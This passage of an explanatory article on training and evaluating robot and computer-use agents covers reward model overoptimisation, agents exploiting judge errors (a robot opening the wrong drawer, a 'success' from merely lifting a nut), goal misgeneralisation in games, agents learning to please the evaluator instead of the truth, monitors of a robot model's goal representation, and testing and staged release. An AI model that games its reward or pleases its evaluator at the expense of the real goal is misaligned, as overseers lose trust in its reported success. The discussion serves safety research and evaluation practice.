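Successes start out 20 times as common as fakes, so at first they replace most of the plain failures. Once few plain failures remain, fakes can only become more common by replacing successes. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when fakes start replacing successes.

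Gao and colleagues found that true quality in reinforcement learning closely followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β how quickly it disappears. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons generally improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance.

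Removing the reward model does not prevent the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation of a reward model also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, such as direct preference optimisation.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the older experiments, a simple test of the finished agent would have exposed the problem, but a recent robot experiment shows that such a test is not always enough. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind HIL-SERL) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores an attempt from camera images and the instruction.

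Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. It also added 10.9 points to the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task but opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one. When the simulator supplied the true result as the reward instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the share of these failures hardly changed.

The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row:

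| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true result | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on repaired Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A person watching the video can easily see which drawer has opened, so this is a reward model error. As in the early rows of the example above, successes and fakes both replace plain failures, so a team that tracked only the success rate would conclude that training had worked.

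Robometer's overall accuracy is misleading too. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that made no progress. When the failures were attempts on the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. The team runs the starting policy, labels between 120 and 512 attempts, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts that wrong-object attempts could replace. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, which is a clear warning. The check was right in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training began, but those studies covered only two tasks. The check also works only if someone has thought of the failure in advance.

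Their fix runs in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object the instruction did not name to its original position, re-renders the images, and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. The resulting policy can run on a real robot, but a team that trains on a real robot can't use this fix.

Cruder failures still happen with off-the-shelf models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often marked attempts as successful when the robot had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

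They reduced these errors with 3 to 10 demonstrations. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept each change that made the judge's verdicts on the demonstrations more accurate. They report better learning on several simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that put a lid on a pot. The search can get stuck on instructions that make the judge reject everything, so they run it several times from different starting points.

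### Limiting the damage from a faulty reward model

The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to the one trained on demonstrations by penalising the KL divergence between them. In the example with fakes, stopping at a strength of 2 instead of 4 avoids the collapse, but a quarter of the attempts are already fakes by then. The team can only find the best stopping point by measuring real success.

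The experiments are not encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was no better with it than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the drawer experiment, gentler optimisation only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving the range of the reward model's training data, but it performed worse because it learned to exploit the penalty too.

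Another precaution is to use several reward models as judges and accept an attempt only if they all rate it a success. If three judges each wrongly accept 20% of failures, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.8%. If each accepts 90% of successes, 73% will pass all three. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* reports that the ZeroGUI system greatly reduced false acceptances by running its judge several times and requiring a unanimous answer.

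But judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. In the drawer experiment, a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's would therefore still have favoured opening the wrong drawer.

A team with only one judge can make it stricter or correct for its errors. The robot-training system in *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 80%. This substantially reduced false acceptances in a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) adjusted the reward to allow for the judge's errors. On three tests of computer use, this raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points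 compared with using the unadjusted verdicts. Such adjustments may become less accurate as training continues, if the agent finds more of the cases that the judge gets wrong.

The most direct way to correct reward model errors is to collect new labels on the agent's latest behaviour. In the feeding task, comparisons that included a spoon behind the head would contradict the learned formula. The need for new labels was already clear in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent sometimes learned to rally endlessly if it was trained on comparisons collected only at the start.

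Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each, would improve quality by βd ln k. With the earlier values of α and β, and d = 4, four rounds would raise quality from about 1.2 to 4.0. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Luo and colleagues provide some experimental support. They trained a success classifier on the true outcomes of simulated attempts. When they used it as the reward, success rose without an increase in wrong-drawer failures. For computer use, the survey describes WebRL, which keeps training its reward model on the agent's current behaviour, but the survey also describes the reliability of judges under prolonged training as an open problem.

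Collecting new labels does not correct rater error. The raters who approved of the hovering hand would have approved of it again if they had seen it from the same camera angle.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even with a perfect reward, training cannot distinguish between two goals that always earn the same amount. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

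One agent trained on video game levels that always had a coin at the end. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. The reward was correct in every training level, but going to the end had always earned the same 10 points as getting the coin.

Other games produced similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned points for opening chests and was trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys were worth nothing.

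The remedy is to train in situations where the intended goal and the wrong one call for different actions. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, even though ignoring the coin would have lost it at most 2% of the total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. To choose the training situations, a team also has to guess which wrong goals the agent might learn.

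One such goal is to satisfy the evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses agents that receive feedback on their answers to questions. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth. The difference would appear only in situations that the evaluator gets wrong. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable agent will generalise badly if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn.

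New instructions, like new layouts, can reveal that a robot has learned the wrong goal. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks. When given prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", the model carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts and got stuck in the other 25. It succeeded 78% of the time with ordinary instructions, so adding "not" made no detectable difference.

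They describe this as goal misgeneralisation. The term doesn't fit exactly, because OpenVLA learned by copying demonstrations and had no reward that could be right or wrong, but the ambiguity is similar. None of the ten instructions used to adapt the model to this scene contained a prohibition, so doing whatever task the instruction named always matched the demonstrations.

The researchers also looked inside the model, which Langosco and colleagues did much less. The word "not" was easy to detect in the model's early layers, but it did not change the task that the later layers represented. A monitor based on that representation flagged all 95 forbidden actions, but also all 25 attempts in which the robot got stuck. It was therefore no better than searching the instruction for "not".

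The monitor was more useful when the researchers changed the instruction partway through an attempt. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time, and the monitor detected disobedience better than standard failure detectors. A separate model that used only the camera images and the instruction did about as well, so a team may not need access to the robot model's internals.

The tests covered one model in one scene, and the model is older than current robot policies. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions separately from the instruction. For example, separate control software could block any movement that would put the bowl on the stove.

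## Testing the agent before and after release

Measures such as a policy's error in predicting demonstrations or its score from a reward model are easy to collect during training, but a team still has to let the agent act to find out whether it does its job.

### Why the agent has to run

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' prediction error on 25 demonstrations that none had trained on with their success in 930 real attempts. The policies came from the earlier ball-and-basket study. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error when its training data included the operators' opening pauses, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its starting position.

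Testing an agent against recorded demonstrations can't reveal that it will never start moving, because the demonstrator always went on to move. An agent that stays still even scores well on the pauses at the start, where staying still is the correct prediction. Cutting those pauses raised the success rate from 5% to 49%, although the measured error got slightly worse.

Part of the mismatch between prediction error and success comes from scoring the policies over different lengths of time. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over comparable lengths. With 200 demonstrations, their prediction errors were almost equal, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Most of that gap came from SmolVLA's arm failing to start. Cowling still recommends using prediction error to decide when to stop training.

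A reward model's score can't replace a trial either, because the agent may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. In one experiment in *Robometer* (2026), a robot had to put corn in a pot. The reward model RoboReward often gave full marks for handling the wrong object, and the trained robot often dropped the corn in the dish rack.

Learned simulators, which generate video of what a robot's actions would cause, may replace some real-world trials. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), one simulator's estimates for six policies had a 0.98 correlation with their real success rates. However, the simulator received each policy's actions as input, so the policies did not have to react to the simulated scenes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other simulators tended to show failed grasps as successes, especially when the true success rate was low.

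### Four measures of performance

Besides success rate and throughput, a team should track two other measures. Takeover rate is how often a person has to step in, and severity is how much harm a failure does. An improvement in one can hide a decline in another, as in this invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate | 95% | 90% |
| Throughput | 19 per hour | 27 per hour |
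| Failures per hour | 1 | 3 |
| Share of failures that break something | 1% | 10% |
| Breakages in 1,000 hours | 10 | 300 |

Throughput rises by 42%, but breakages increase thirtyfold. Conversely, π\*0.6 became more reliable at assembling boxes after its first round of practice, but its throughput fell.

Takeovers make the success rate harder to interpret, because a person may have rescued the attempt. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), the warehouse robot company Ultra reports packing customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. That could mean one long rescue or a hundred ten-second ones, which would make very different demands on staff. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, counts interventions per load. Including Weave's own recordings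 in the model's general training halved that number.

### How many attempts are enough

If an agent fails with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 13.9% of the time would still succeed in all of 20 attempts with probability

(1 − 0.139)^20 = 0.05.

After 20 successes in 20 attempts, a team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. To show that it is below 1%, the team needs 299 attempts without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. After n attempts without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. If one attempt fails, the team needs 473 attempts in total to show a rate below 1%. At 200 seconds each, even 299 attempts would take the laundry robot more than 16 hours, not counting resets.

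Published tests usually use 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, found no trial count for 19 of 89 methods tested on real robots. Ten trials leave the true success rate very uncertain. Seven successes in ten give a 95% interval of 40% to 89%, and nine give 60% to 98%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

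These calculations also overstate the evidence if one attempt affects the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory work in which each job starts in the state the previous job left. A misplaced part could spoil several jobs, so the paper recommends counting whole runs rather than single jobs, or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

### Comparing two versions fairly

A team needs about 200 attempts with each version to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one, if it wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It also has to test both versions under the same conditions. In Cowling's tests, the same Diffusion Policy models started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in ordinary room light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. A team that tests the old version one day and the new one the next could mistake the effect of different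 lighting for an improvement in the agent.

In a blind, interleaved comparison, the evaluator sets up a scene and runs both versions of the agent from the same starting position, in random order, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then changes the scene and runs both again. Interleaving the runs means that changes in the room affect both versions about equally, and blinding keeps the evaluator's hopes from influencing borderline verdicts.

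Suppose that in 50 such pairs, both versions succeed in 30, both fail in 8, only the new version succeeds in 10, and only the old version succeeds in 2. The 38 ties give no evidence about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 12 pairs would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time.

Checking this figure after every pair and stopping once it drops below 5% would produce too many false alarms. Snyder and colleagues offer a test that allows early stopping. A running score starts at 1, and after each pair the software multiplies it by

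1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old versions' results, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. If ξ is 0.5, a win for the new version multiplies the score by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The team declares an improvement if the score reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. Eight wins with no losses would be enough. The full method adjusts ξ as results arrive.

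Evaluators can give partial credit, which often reveals a difference between two policies sooner than recording only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

### A controlled evaluation and two distributed ones

Toyota Research Institute tested whether training a robot on many tasks helps it learn a particular one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then trained it further on each test task. The team used blind, interleaved trials to compare it with policies trained only on the test task.

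Each policy made 50 real attempts and usually 200 simulated ones per task and condition, for a total of 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated attempts. Evaluators matched each scene to a reference image laid over the live camera view. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of real attempts and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts.

The generally trained model did better overall. For setting a breakfast table, it needed only 15% of the task's demonstrations to beat a policy trained on all of them. Results for single tasks were less clear, even with 50 attempts. Of five long real-world tasks, it had a statistically clear lead on two when measured by success rate and on four when measured by partial credit.

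Its advantage was easier to see in unfamiliar conditions. Under normal conditions, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks from its general training. When the team changed things such as lighting, colours and camera positions, it was clearly better on 10. Testing only under normal conditions would have missed much of the benefit.

The TRI LBM Team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Its own analysis does not cover the variation between training runs. The team found a data-processing error after the tests and did not repeat them, though a smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had little effect under normal conditions.

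A single laboratory can test policies in only a few settings. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. A server assigned each evaluator two anonymous policies to run back to back, and the evaluator scored both and chose the better one. The 612 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from pairs was closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was, probably in part because the pairs and the full ranking used the same tasks. Because evaluators choose all the test conditions, it is hard to isolate the effect of one factor, such as the camera angle.

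In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without training any of them for the tasks. The general models were competitive with the specialised ones, but no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Overall success was 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

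A high rank therefore does not mean that a policy is ready for use, and the top-ranked model may not even be the best one to start from. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models without task-specific training, but first after each had trained on 100 demonstrations per task. The two tests used different tasks, but a team would still be wise to compare models after training them on its own task.

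### Changing one condition at a time

Tests for distribution shift are most informative when each one changes a single condition:

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The robot moves to another kitchen | Objects, instructions and software |
| Objects | The robot handles unfamiliar mugs | Room, instructions and software |
| Users | New people phrase requests in their own words | Task, setting and software |
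| Software version | An update moves the Save button | Task, files and instructions |

The TRI LBM Team tested new stations and new objects separately. In one test, the robots worked at stations that had supplied no training data for the task, with the objects arranged as before. In another, they handled at least five unfamiliar versions of each key object, amid varying clutter. If success drops only with new objects, a team should record training data with more objects rather than in more rooms. It should then test some combinations of changes, to catch shortcuts the robots may have learned.

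Fifty attempts with five new mugs are good evidence about those mugs but weak evidence about others. Even if the robot handles all five reliably, by the formula above it could still fail with up to 45% of other mugs. More attempts with the same five would not lower that limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that narrow confidence limits do not establish robustness to new conditions.

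The test items also have to be new to the agent. π0.7's air-fryer task may not have been new. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a training video in which another robot opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. A team should search its training data for close matches before calling a task unfamiliar.

### Releasing a new version

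Testing before release will miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, 300 tests have only a 26% chance of revealing it, while the first 5,000 attempts after release have a 99% chance. The release therefore has to limit the damage while the team keeps looking. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run a fixed set of regression tests that includes every serious failure found so far, as well as ordinary work. Cursor tests each version of Composer before release. The new version should not get worse on any important group of tasks, even if its average improves. Some tests should stay out of training and tuning, so that the agent can't become good at the tests alone.
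2. Supervise the first real attempts. Before a policy joins RoboArena's general pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in several scenes, ready to intervene. The need is real: evaluators for RoboColosseum stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single attempt because it was unsafe.
3. Limit irreversible actions with software outside the policy. It can require approval before a coding agent deletes data or sends messages, or cap a robot's force and keep the robot out of certain areas.
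4. Release the version to a small share of users or robots, perhaps 1%, then 10% and then half. Keep the old version running alongside it, so that both face the same conditions.
5. Watch all four measures for each site and type of task, along with how often the agent declines to act.
6. Decide in advance when to roll back. Any serious injury or unrecoverable loss should stop the release immediately. Less serious problems need a numerical limit.

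For example, suppose the old version needs 4 takeovers per 100 attempts, and the team will roll back the new version if it needs 15 or more in its first 200 attempts. If the takeover rate hasn't changed, the team will still roll back about 2% of the time by chance. If the rate has doubled, they will roll back about two times in three. With a lower limit, they would roll back more bad releases but also more good ones.

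### What monitoring found in Waymo's robotaxis

Driverless cars show why monitoring has to continue after a fix. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the new software.

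That alone doesn't prove the fix failed. Suppose the cars made 10 errors in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses before the fix and 15 in 30,000 afterwards. Most of the errors would have come after the fix, but the error rate would have halved. To judge a fix, a team has to record how often the agent meets the situation as well as how often it goes wrong.

The same month, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways, and days later the company filed two more recalls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state acted because three cars had driven into construction zones and another had tried to pass a patrol car that was controlling traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The recalls covered closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo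 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they affected all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, so a team that watched only for crashes would have missed it. The company was still developing a remedy for the fault when it announced the recalls. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version handled the situation safely. Otherwise the operator has to keep the agent out of that situation until a fix is ready, as happened with the freeway ban in California.
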